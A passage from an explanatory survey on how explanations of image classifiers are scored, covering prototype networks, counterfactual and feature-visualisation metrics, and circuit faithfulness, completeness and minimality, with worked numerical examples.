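Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to resist such changes. They covered random rectangles in the training images and penalised the network if a prototype's similarity map changed when everything outside the highlighted region was removed. In ProtoPNet, this training cut the average weakening of the match from 23.7% to 1.7% with no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. They drew the maps the same way as before, so the score improved because the network had changed. An evaluator can compare several attribution maps for one fixed network, but a prototype score usually reflects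 both the network and its explanation, so it is little help to someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

### Contributions that add up

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact sum down to the pixels. It uses B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and multiply their input by weights that depend on that input, so for any one image a stack of them is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Between two of the network's layers, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few concepts from a learned dictionary. These concepts take the place of prototypes, and the later layers receive only this combination. The logit is then the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one photograph, a "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

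This fixes the failure of completeness and removes the enlarged grid. But completeness is a weak guarantee, because maps that disagree can all satisfy it. The matrix also changes whenever the image or the concepts do, so deleting "yellow" won't necessarily lower the logit by 4.3%. In ProtoPNet's last layer, by contrast, deleting a term changes the logit by exactly the amount shown on the score sheet.

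### Does this look like that?

Even a perfectly placed heat map shows only where the match is. Pixel-removal scores test that location, not what the two patches have in common, which is the main thing a prototype explanation adds. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers, note that a match does not specify whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. One remedy they describe is to change a single property, such as colour, and see whether the prototype still responds. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses the same problem by adding a further explanation to each of ProtoPNet's prototypes.

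Networks can also match patches for reasons that people do not see. Sacha and colleagues report that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that similarity in ProtoPNet's feature space can differ from similarity in the image, and that its explanations do not withstand changes such as JPEG compression. A compressed photo of a bird looks much the same to a person, so a prototype that stops matching it must have depended on details that people barely notice.

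In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked paid online workers to judge prototypes from several networks trained on images of birds, cars and animals. The workers judged separately whether a prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject and whether the region it matched in a new image showed the same thing.

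| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and matched region similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% |

People accepted most of the prototypes but rejected most of the comparisons. These ratings measure plausibility, and a low rating can have more than one cause. The network may match two patches because of a texture that people overlook, in which case the explanation is accurate but uninformative. Or the match may be sensible but the highlighting wrong, because Davoodi and colleagues marked the regions with the same kind of heat map that Wolf and colleagues criticise.

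Automatic scores are meant to measure this without people. Purity, from the 2023 network PIP-Net, is the fraction of a prototype's image patches that overlap the same labelled part of the object. If eight of ten patches include the beak, purity is 0.8. Consistency scores similarly measure whether a prototype picks out the same thing across images, and robustness (or stability) scores measure whether it still does so when the image changes slightly. Elhadri and colleagues also report another kind of instability, where training the same design again can produce different prototypes. As with heat maps from two training runs, this may simply mean that the two networks work differently.

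Purity and many consistency scores need images with labelled parts, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues point out that a network's concepts may not correspond to any label. Theirs included a ship's mast, which nobody had labelled, and the blaze on a dog's face, which is smaller than the labelled part. Their C²-score uses DINOv2, a separate vision network, instead of labels. For each image *I* on which concept *k* is active, it averages DINOv2's features over the pixels, weighted by the concept's attribution map, to get a summary *E_k*(*I*). It then compares the summaries from different images:

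consistency_k = Σ_{I≠J} *s_k*(*I*) · *s_k*(*J*) · cos( *E_k*(*I*), *E_k*(*J*) )

where *s_k*(*I*) is image *I*'s share of the concept's total activation, and the cosine is 1 when two summaries point the same way. The C²-score is the average over all concepts minus the consistency of a random concept with random maps. The subtraction matters because concepts that belong to one class would otherwise look consistent merely because their images are alike. The formula has a side effect, however. It leaves out each image's comparison with itself, so a concept that is equally active on just two images can reach at most 0.5, while one spread over many images can approach 1.

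Using DINOv2 removes the need for labels but makes the score depend on a second network's measure of similarity. More fundamentally, none of these scores measures faithfulness. If a network uses one prototype for both beaks and twigs, a faithful explanation of it will have low purity. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net skin-lesion classifier with a prototype for the coloured patches that appear only in photographs of benign lesions. Like the corner map of the decoy digit, that prototype exposes a spurious cue, even if it looks irrelevant to a doctor.

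### How many prototypes does a decision need?

ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for the 200 bird species, too many to read for each photograph, so authors commonly show the ten that match best. Davoodi and colleagues checked whether those ten are enough. They kept only the top 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 100 prototypes for each image and counted how often the reduced network made the same decision as the full one. This sufficiency test removes prototypes instead of pixels, so it leaves the photograph intact and avoids out-of-distribution images.

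ProtoPNet needed relatively few of its prototypes to reach the same decisions as with the full set. ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions with ten prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202. In most cases, then, the ten prototypes a user usually sees would be too few to produce the prediction they are supposed to explain, even though every term may be correct.

Davoodi and colleagues ranked prototypes by how strongly they matched, ignoring each match's weight in the final sum. Ten prototypes chosen by weight times similarity might preserve more than 12% of decisions. The 12% figure is still the right one for the usual display, which shows the strongest matches.

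They then took only images for which ten prototypes were enough and asked people to guess the network's decision from the explanation. People were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 49% for ProtoPool. Participants saw each prototype's class number and relative strength, so they could have guessed well by tallying these numbers without comparing any pictures. The 96% therefore shows that people can easily read ProtoPNet's score sheet, which they could do even if its pictures misled them.

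ProtoPool's designers wanted to make explanations simpler by sharing prototypes between classes, and it stores about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet. Sharing probably also explains why it needs so many for a single decision, since a match with a prototype that belongs to several species does little to distinguish them. ProtoPool is therefore simpler for someone inspecting everything a network has stored, but ProtoPNet is simpler for someone checking a single decision. Elhadri and colleagues found no established way to choose the number of prototypes and no consensus on how to evaluate the explanations.

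## How are generated images and counterfactuals scored?

A prototype usually comes from a real photograph, but feature visualisations and counterfactuals are new pictures that a program makes by changing pixels until the network responds in a chosen way. Whoever writes the program chooses which changes to allow, and that choice affects both the picture and its scores.

### Gradient ascent on an image

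In feature visualisation, each uphill step from the starting noise follows the gradient of the unit's activation *a* minus a penalty:

*x* ← *x* + η · ∂/∂*x* [ *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) ]

Here η is the step size and *R*, the regulariser, is high for images the researcher wants to avoid. The simplest choice is ‖*x*‖², as in the earlier formula. If the unit computes a plain weighted sum, *a*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, the ascent stops where *w* − 2λ*x* = 0, which gives *x* = *w*/(2λ). This image is a scaled copy of the unit's weights, so it is about as faithful as an image can be.

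Deeper units need stronger restrictions, because plain ascent on them produces images that look like noise. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reviews the remedies. Some researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image. Others shift and rotate it between steps, so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. A widely used 2017 method by Olah and colleagues builds the image from waves instead of single pixels, which dampens fine detail. MACO, a 2023 method, fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical image and adjusts only how the waves line up.

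Each restriction makes the picture easier to read but can rule out images that would activate the unit more strongly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore doubt whether the attractive results accurately show what a network responds to (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020).

DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published in 2015, often raises the activations of a whole layer at once, so a cloud in the starting photograph that slightly resembles a dog turns into a dog.

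### From DeepDream to a counterfactual

Suppose the ascent starts from the open-topped 4 and raises the logit for "9" relative to the logit for "4". If the penalty is for distance from the original image, the program maximises

*f*₉(*x̃*) − *f*₄(*x̃*) − λ · *d*(*x*, *x̃*)

and stops as soon as "9" is ahead. The result is a counterfactual, though not necessarily the closest one. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the usual definition for a classifier with two classes, where *f* is positive for the original class:

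minimise *d*(*x*, *x̃*) subject to *f*(*x̃*) < 0 and *x̃* ∈ *M*

*M* is the set of realistic images. Without that last condition, the smallest change is often one that nobody can see.

The 4 from the beginning had a logit of 9 for "4" and 5 for "9", a lead of 4. Suppose that fully inking any one of six pixels in the gap would reduce the lead by 0.7, and that changing any of the other 778 pixels across its full range would reduce it by 0.1. Suppose also that these effects add up and that every pixel has room to move in the direction that reduces the lead. Inking all six gap pixels then reduces the lead by 4.2 and flips the class. So does shifting all 784 pixels by 4.9% of their range, since 0.049 × (6 × 0.7 + 778 × 0.1) = 4.02.

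| Edit | Pixels changed | Sum of changes | Euclidean distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink the gap | **6** | **6.0** | 2.45 | 1.00 |
| Shift every pixel | 784 | 38.4 | **1.37** | **0.05** |

Even the meaning of "smallest" therefore depends on the measure. Joining the tips is the smaller change by the first two measures, and adding a faint haze is smaller by the other two. The haze can be far fainter in a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. If each of the photograph's 150,528 values had a weight of 0.1, changing 7% of them by one grey level out of 255 would remove the same lead.

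Researchers call an image with such a change an adversarial example. It is a faithful explanation because the change does flip the class. It could also be useful to an engineer worried about tampering. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network distinguishes 4s from 9s, because the original and changed images look identical to them.

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a program to generate counterfactuals, with the usual penalty for distance from the original image. The program learned to return the original with invisible noise that changed the classification, which met the stated requirements but was useless to a person.

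### Making the change visible

One remedy is to train the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It then resists invisible changes, so the smallest change that alters its prediction tends to be larger and easier to see. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that feature visualisations of a robust ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful to people than those of the ordinary version. But robust training produces a different network, so the new images do not explain the original, as with Sacha and colleagues' retrained ProtoPNet.

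One can also keep the classifier and search only among images that a generative model, trained on real photographs, can produce. This discourages noise but makes it harder to tell where the content comes from. In an example from Bender and colleagues, the label for a face changes from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair gets darker or when a beard appears. If an edit did both at once, the new label would not show whether the classifier responds to beards. The generative model might have added the beard because beards and dark hair often occur together in its training data. Adding only the beard to the original face would help show whether the classifier responds to it. Görgün and colleagues see the same problem in feature visualisations made with generative models.

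A generative model does not remove the original difficulty either. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output can also vary erratically among realistic images, so the smallest realistic edit may still exploit a quirk. They therefore train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradients until the original classifier's prediction changes. This favours features that matter over a wide range of images. But the quirks are part of the original network's behaviour, so a search designed to avoid them gives an incomplete account of that behaviour.

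Chowdhury and colleagues instead use the features *z* that enter the classifier's last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. With *w* and *b* for the differences between the two classes' weights and biases, they move the features straight towards the boundary:

*z_k* = *z* − 2*k* · (*w* · *z* + *b*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖²

At *k* = 0.5 the two classes tie, and at *k* = 1 their relative probabilities have swapped. A trained generator turns each *z_k* into an image, so a user can watch a 4 gradually become a 9. The classifier determines the direction of the change, but the generator, which is trained partly to produce realistic images, affects what the change looks like.

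### What the scores reward

Papers on image counterfactuals commonly report flip rate, distance and realism. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) defines flip rate as the share of counterfactuals that change the classifier's prediction. For distance, it uses LPIPS, which compares two images by the internal activations of a separate network and agrees better with human judgements of similarity than pixel differences do. For realism, it uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which summarises the network features of two sets of images by their means μ and covariances Σ:

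FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Zero is best. The formula applies to whole sets, so a good FID is compatible with some very odd individual pictures.

Sparsity is the number of things a counterfactual changes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts input features, which for an image could be pixels. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a score that counts attributes, such as a smile or glasses. The last column of the table below gives the expected result for invisible noise that flips the class.

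| Score | What it measures | Invisible noise |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of images that change class | Perfect |
| Distance | Difference from the original | Excellent |
| Sparsity | Number of pixels or attributes changed | Poor for pixels, good for attributes |
| Realism | Resemblance to real images, for example by FID | Good |
| Oracle score | Whether separately trained classifiers agree on the new class | Usually poor |
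| Diversity | Differences among several counterfactuals for one image | Poor |
| Stability | Whether similar images get similar counterfactuals | Good |

A method can therefore do well on flip rate, distance and realism without showing a person anything. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) leaves out distance and realism scores and argues that proximity "rewards the wrong thing" because many small scattered changes score well. It counts only flips that an independently trained classifier reproduces.

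That rule can also reject a counterfactual that correctly exposes a classifier's fault. In the decoy digits, repainting the corner squares from grey level 155 to 30 could change the prediction from 4 to 9 for a network that relies on them. A second classifier trained on plain digits would still predict 4, so the rule would reject the counterfactual. A second classifier trained on the same decoys might accept it. Bender and colleagues make a related argument that a poor-quality image that reveals the features the classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't.

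Other scores conflict even when the edits are visible:

- **Flip rate and distance.** An exact copy of the original has a distance of zero, changes no pixels and looks real, but never flips the class. Any successful edit has to give up some distance.
- **Distance and readability.** Bender and colleagues imagine a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". A faint change to unrelated pixels would be closest, but changing the mouth decisively would be easier to understand.
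- **Distance and diversity.** Once a method has returned the closest counterfactual, any different one is at least as far away.
- **Distance and stability.** Suppose a one-pixel classifier gives one class to values between −1 and 1 and another class to everything else. The closest counterfactual for 0.01 is just above 1, and for −0.01 it is just below −1. The inputs differ by 0.02 but the counterfactuals differ by about 2.

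Many of the other scores also depend on the choice of distance. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a distance function in all its counterfactual scores except validity (whether the class changes) and sparsity. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts a counterfactual as successful if it changes the class and its distance from the original image is below a threshold *t*. With a Euclidean threshold of 2, the haze over the 4 would succeed and the joined tips would fail, but a threshold of ten changed pixels would reverse these results.

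### Three requirements that cannot all hold

Those conflicts depend on the image and the classifier. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that some requirements are incompatible for any method that has to work for every classifier. They treat an input as a finite list of features and an explanation as a set of feature values that would lead to another class. Three of their nine axioms are:

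- **Success**: every input gets at least one explanation.
- **Novelty**: the explanation contains only values that the input does not already have.
- **Strong Validity**: every input that contains those values gets a class other than the original one, whatever its remaining features are.

A simplified version of their proof uses only two features, whether a digit's top is closed and whether it has a stroke at the lower left. Suppose a classifier outputs "9" if the top is closed and there is no stroke, and "not 9" otherwise. The input has an open top and no stroke, so the classifier outputs "not 9".

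Novelty allows the explanation to mention a closed top or an added lower-left stroke, but not the absence of the stroke, because the input already lacks it. "Closed top" flips this input but violates Strong Validity, because a digit with a closed top and the stroke is still "not 9". Adding the stroke gives "not 9" whether or not the top is closed. Only a closed top with no stroke guarantees "9", but that combination violates Novelty, so no explanation is left and Success fails.

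A method has to give up Success, Novelty or Strong Validity. Without Success, it returns no counterfactual for some images. Without Novelty, it may have to list much of the original picture along with the change. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods give up Strong Validity, including every method that looks for the closest input with another class. These methods find a change that works for the image at hand, so a user shown such a counterfactual shouldn't conclude that the same edit would change the classification of other 4s.

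They also rule out a general explanation for a whole class. Suppose a classifier takes two binary features and outputs 1 when they are equal. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same class but no values in common. An explanation that contained only new values and was the same for both inputs would have to be empty.

Another of their results explains why papers compare methods by distance but seldom report how far each method is from the true minimum. For classifiers given as logical formulas with yes-or-no features, checking that an edit flips the class is fast, but verifying that no closer edit exists is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

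The theorems concern guarantees for every input and every classifier. A particular classifier may satisfy all three axioms, and a method that occasionally fails one may still be useful.

### Can people predict a unit from its picture?

A feature visualisation has no original image to compare it with, so flip rate and distance do not apply. Researchers can still test whether it helps people predict the unit's behaviour. Borowski and colleagues showed participants pictures that strongly or weakly excite a unit of Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet, and asked them which of two new photographs would excite it more. The pictures were either visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method or real photographs from ImageNet.

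People were right 82% of the time with the synthetic pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time with real photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. This experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 replicated the findings. When people saw just one strongly exciting picture, they were right 65% of the time if it was synthetic and 73% if it was real. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that looked especially interpretable gave about the same results as random ones.

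Real photographs had an advantage in this task because the test images were also photographs. They can also help people choose correctly while misunderstanding what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, photographs of whole dogs will help people pick out another dog, even if they think the unit responds to ears. Supporters of feature visualisation have argued that synthetic pictures isolate the feature that causes the response.

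Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each, in one copy where this reduced the activation most and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions.

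| Pictures shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Real photographs, blurred photographs, or real and synthetic together | 66–67% |

The visualisations helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. A participant who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores. The squares were too large to distinguish fine details, which may have hidden some advantage of the synthetic pictures.

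Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Real photographs were more helpful than synthetic pictures in every network for which the researchers tested both, including the robust one. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make the units easier to interpret.

The percentages are less reliable. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly exciting pictures with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what excites a unit. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but they were 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because participants could still use the weakly exciting pictures to eliminate the wrong answer. The ResNet scored higher in the 2023 study, 83% to 80%, but the transformer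 improved more over these new baselines, by about 26 points to 23. Elimination probably doesn't explain why real photographs beat synthetic images, because they also did when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly exciting picture and no weakly exciting ones.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks. People either clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in words. Each explanation combined a synthetic picture, nine photographs and their heat maps, so the results do not isolate the value of feature visualisation. Colin and colleagues scored the clicks against a RISE attribution map. They found that another attribution method ranked the networks in broadly the same order, but the test still depends on attribution maps, whose faithfulness is disputed.

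The test results are also a reason not to rely on people's confidence in their own understanding. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 came last of six networks on the clicking task.

### A donut for a feather detector

A visualisation can also be clear and wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered Inception V1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs but its visualisation showed a donut. They added a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image produced during visualisation. With *F* for the activation of the feather unit, *D* for that of a donut unit and *k* for a large constant, the altered unit computes

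*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

For a photograph, *E* is 1, which removes the first term and leaves *F*. During gradient ascent, *E* is 0, which removes the second term and leaves *D*, so the resulting image is a donut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another trick gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy. An auditor who relied on visualisations to check a network supplied by someone else could therefore miss what it does.

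Few people would manipulate their own network this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception V1. They compared the activations that a class visualisation produced in each layer with those produced by real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored about 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. This means the network processes a visualisation of "cat" largely differently from a photograph of a cat, even though both activate the "cat" output.

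Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and the values there, does not generally tell you what it does in between. One unit might respond only to a nearly perfect 4, while another responds to almost anything except a blank page. Both could have the same maximum at the same perfect 4 and the same minimum at the blank page, so their visualisations would be the same. The proof covers neural networks in general and even convex functions. It rules out a guarantee that visualisations reveal how a unit behaves, but people could still do better than chance with them in the experiments. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas, such as where to look for a planted bug, and confirming those ideas by other means.

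VITAL is designed to make generated images look more like photographs. It adjusts an image until the distribution of activations in several layers matches that of real images, such as photographs of the class, rather than maximising an activation. DeepInversion also uses statistics of the network's features. The table compares VITAL with earlier methods on a ResNet-50, and the last column shows how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised the intended class.

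| Method | Network assigns intended class | FID (low is good) | CLIP recognises class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves (Olah and colleagues) | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | **100%** | **36** | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | **66.6%** |

The first two methods explicitly raise the class logit, yet the network usually assigned their pictures to another class. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features that mislead the network. DeepInversion has the best FID, but CLIP recognised its pictures less than half as often as VITAL's, so the two measures of natural appearance rank the methods differently.

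VITAL gets a good FID partly because it directly matches the features of real images, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge. It would probably also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of activations for the same reason. In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of earlier methods and described the intended class more accurately. These results show that the pictures are recognisable, but not that the network's output depends on what is in them, since matching photographs of a class can also reproduce features that the class output ignores. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this for inner units by weighting activations with LRP, but the picture then depends on the accuracy of that attribution method.

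## How is a circuit scored?

Feature visualisation suggests what excites a unit but not how the network computes the unit's response, which a circuit explanation tries to show. The standard examples come from Inception V1, in which Olah and colleagues (2020) traced curve detectors in early layers and object detectors in later ones. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, describe Olah and colleagues' circuit for a car detector. It has three kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one filter's output to another filter. These kernels link the car detector to units for windows, wheels and car bodies in the previous layer, and their weights determine where in the image each part should be.

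Anyone who offers this circuit as an explanation claims that these three units produce the car detector's response, that its many other inputs hardly matter, and that each unit detects what its label says. A curve circuit involves the same claims about simpler patterns. Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies leaving out the other inputs, and how much of the car detector's original behaviour remains without them. Circuit scores are mainly meant to answer these questions.

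### Cutting a circuit out of a network

Hamblin and colleagues automated the search by pruning. For a chosen filter with response *f*(*x*), they look for a set *C* of at most κ kernels that changes the response as little as possible when every other kernel is set to zero:

minimise Σ_x | *f*(*x*) − *f_C*(*x*) | subject to |*C*| ≤ κ

The pruned network isn't retrained, because the goal is to find a circuit that already exists in the original network. There are far too many sets of kernels to try them all, so the method scores each kernel by the average of |*a* · ∂*f*/∂*a*| over the activations *a* that it produces, and keeps the kernels with the highest scores. This score is essentially gradient times input, applied inside the network.

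In AlexNet, an ImageNet network, one third-layer filter depends on 12,864 kernels. A circuit of 13 kernels gave responses that correlated highly with the filter's original responses over 2,000 photographs. Other filters lost their behaviour much earlier in pruning. Hamblin and colleagues scored circuits by the absolute value of this correlation. This measure is lenient, because a circuit that responded half as strongly as the original, or in exactly the opposite way, would get a perfect score.

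In small networks, researchers can test each component directly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with a whole MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifier and ablate one component at a time, using single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10. If the logits stay within a set tolerance, they leave the component out. The remaining components form the circuit.

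*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) does something similar with the connections of large vision transformers. Its circuits for single ImageNet classes used fewer than 10% of the connections and kept nearly all of the accuracy on images of those classes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a circuit *C* in a network *M*, an evaluator leaves some parts running, ablates the rest and records the output. Write *m*(*S*) for the average output, such as the logit for "4", when only the parts in *S* run normally. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has two formulas that work equally well for image classifiers:

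faithfulness = [ *m*(*C*) − *m*(∅) ] / [ *m*(*M*) − *m*(∅) ]

completeness = [ *m*(*M* ∖ *C*) − *m*(∅) ] / [ *m*(*M*) − *m*(∅) ]

Here ∅ means that everything is ablated, and *M* ∖ *C* is the network without the circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the full output. The ideal completeness is 0, meaning the rest of the network can't produce the behaviour by itself. (The completeness axiom for attribution maps is unrelated.) *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) applies both ideas to vision networks and compares the damage from ablating a circuit with that from ablating the same number of neurons outside it.

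Wang and colleagues had proposed a stricter version of completeness in 2023 for a circuit in a language model. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets it out, the circuit should still behave like the full network after the same damage to both. For every set *K* of the circuit's parts,

| *m*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *m*(*M* ∖ *K*) | should be small.

Their minimality criterion says that no part is idle. For every part *v* there should be some set *K* of the other parts such that

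| *m*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *m*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) | is large.

A network with three hidden units shows why these criteria give different results. Units *a* and *b* both detect the gap at the top of an open-topped 4, and the network outputs 1 if either is active and 0 otherwise. Unit *c* has no effect on the output. The input image is an open-topped 4, so *a* and *b* are both active. Ablating a unit sets it to zero.

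| Circuit | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Completeness (ideal 0) | Units one can remove alone without any change | Idle units by Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| *a*, *b* | 1 | 0 | *a* or *b* | None |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 0 | *a*, *b* or *c* | *c* |

The circuit with only *a* is as small as a faithful circuit can be, but its completeness is the worst possible because *b* fully compensates when *a* is removed. Adding *b* makes the circuit complete, but each unit then looks superfluous when removed alone. Wang and colleagues' test avoids this by letting the evaluator remove *b* before measuring the effect of *a*. This requires a search over sets of parts. A circuit of 20 neurons has 524,288 possible sets *K* for each neuron, so in practice evaluators have to sample them or use a simpler test.

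The usual search removes one part at a time and drops whichever of *a* or *b* it tries first. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports the same result for language models, where greedy searches only partly recovered such either-or arrangements and produced incomplete circuits.

Which of the two circuits is better depends on what it is for. The smaller one is enough to show one way the network can recognise the gap. An engineer who wants to stop the network from recognising it needs both units, since disabling *a* alone would achieve nothing.

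### How small is minimal?

Some papers don't test for idle parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies language models, measures minimality as the share of connections that the circuit keeps. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a six-unit network that takes two binary inputs. The units compute *v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and *v*₆ = 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output is the XOR of all six units, which always equals *x*₂ because the other terms cancel out.

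| Kind of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular unit | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | Removing any group of units, and no faithful circuit is smaller | *v*₁ |

All four circuits reproduce the output perfectly. A search that has reached *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ gets stuck there, because removing *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. The last two circuits share no units, and one passes *x*₂ straight through while the other reconstructs it from *x*₁ and *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂. A researcher who stopped at the subset-minimal circuit would therefore describe a computation that the network doesn't need.

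### More accurate than the network

The choice of *m* also matters. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) look for circuits that don't depend on a few example images. They repeat the search on random subsets of a class's images and keep only the units that nearly every search includes. This guarantees, with high confidence, that the circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or swaps a limited number of examples (one, in their main vision experiments).

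Anani and colleagues score each circuit by its accuracy on images of its own class. With a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the full network scored 78%, ordinary circuits 83% and certified circuits 95%. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%. They take these results as evidence that the certified circuits capture the concept better and leave out spurious cues.

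However, 94% accuracy indicates poor faithfulness here. If the network is right on 7% of the images and the circuit on 94%, they must disagree on at least 87%. A circuit that answered "digital watch" to every image would have perfect accuracy on photographs of digital watches. In the digital watch circuit, certification removed units that respond mainly to hands and wrists. If the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful circuit should include those units. Someone debugging the network would want to see them, just as they would want to see the corner map of the decoy digit.

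### What goes in place of the missing parts

An evaluator who ablates part of a network has to put something in its place, much like someone who removes pixels from an image. The usual choices are zero, the part's average activation over a dataset, and its activation on another input (called resampling or patching).

Suppose a network's logit for "4" is 3*a* + *s*. Unit *a* is 1 on a 4 and 0 on a 9, and unit *s* is 2 on every image. The dataset is half 4s and half 9s. On a 4, the full network outputs 5. The table shows the output when only one unit keeps its own activation.

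| Replacement | Only *a* kept | Only *s* kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2 |
| Average activation | 5 | 3.5 |
| Activation on a 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Activation on another 4 | 5 | 5 |

If the units outside the circuit are set to zero, the circuit needs both *a* and *s*. If they are replaced with their averages or with activations from a 9, *a* is enough, because the replacement leaves *s* unchanged. With activations from another 4, even *s* alone seems to be enough, because the replacement restores the evidence from *a*. None of these outputs is wrong. Setting units to zero tests what produces the whole logit, while using activations from a 9 tests what distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

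The best-known study of this problem, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), concerns language models. It retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which chooses the right name to complete a sentence about two people. The circuit originally reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues varied what replaced the ablated parts, ablated connections instead of whole components, and changed which word positions they ablated. Depending on the combination, this percentage ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

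The average also hid large differences between sentences. If a circuit recovers 50% of the preference on one sentence and 150% on another, its average is 100%, although it matches the model on neither. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case too.

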